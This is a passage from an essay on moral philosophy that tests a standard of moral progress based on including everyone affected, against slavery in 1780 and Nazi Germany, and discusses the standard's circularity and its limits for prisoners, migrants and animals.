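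People could have applied this standard to slavery in 1780. Nobody had invited enslaved people into the debate, one of the main legal defences of slavery was a fiction, and slave-owners weren't looking for terms that their captives could accept. In Germany after 1933, the government forced one group out of public debate and lied to everyone else about it. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), argue that people narrow their moral concern when they see outsiders as a threat and can widen it when they feel secure. If so, the regime's constant talk of "national enemies" was an early warning that people could have recognised.

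The standard is still somewhat circular, because the demand to hear everyone is itself a moral view that many people in 1780 would have rejected. But unlike a restatement of current values, it can conflict with present opinion. Some treatment of prisoners or migrants that most voters now accept might fail it. It doesn't directly settle Brown's example of eating meat, because animals can't take part in the conversation and people would first have to agree on who may speak for them.
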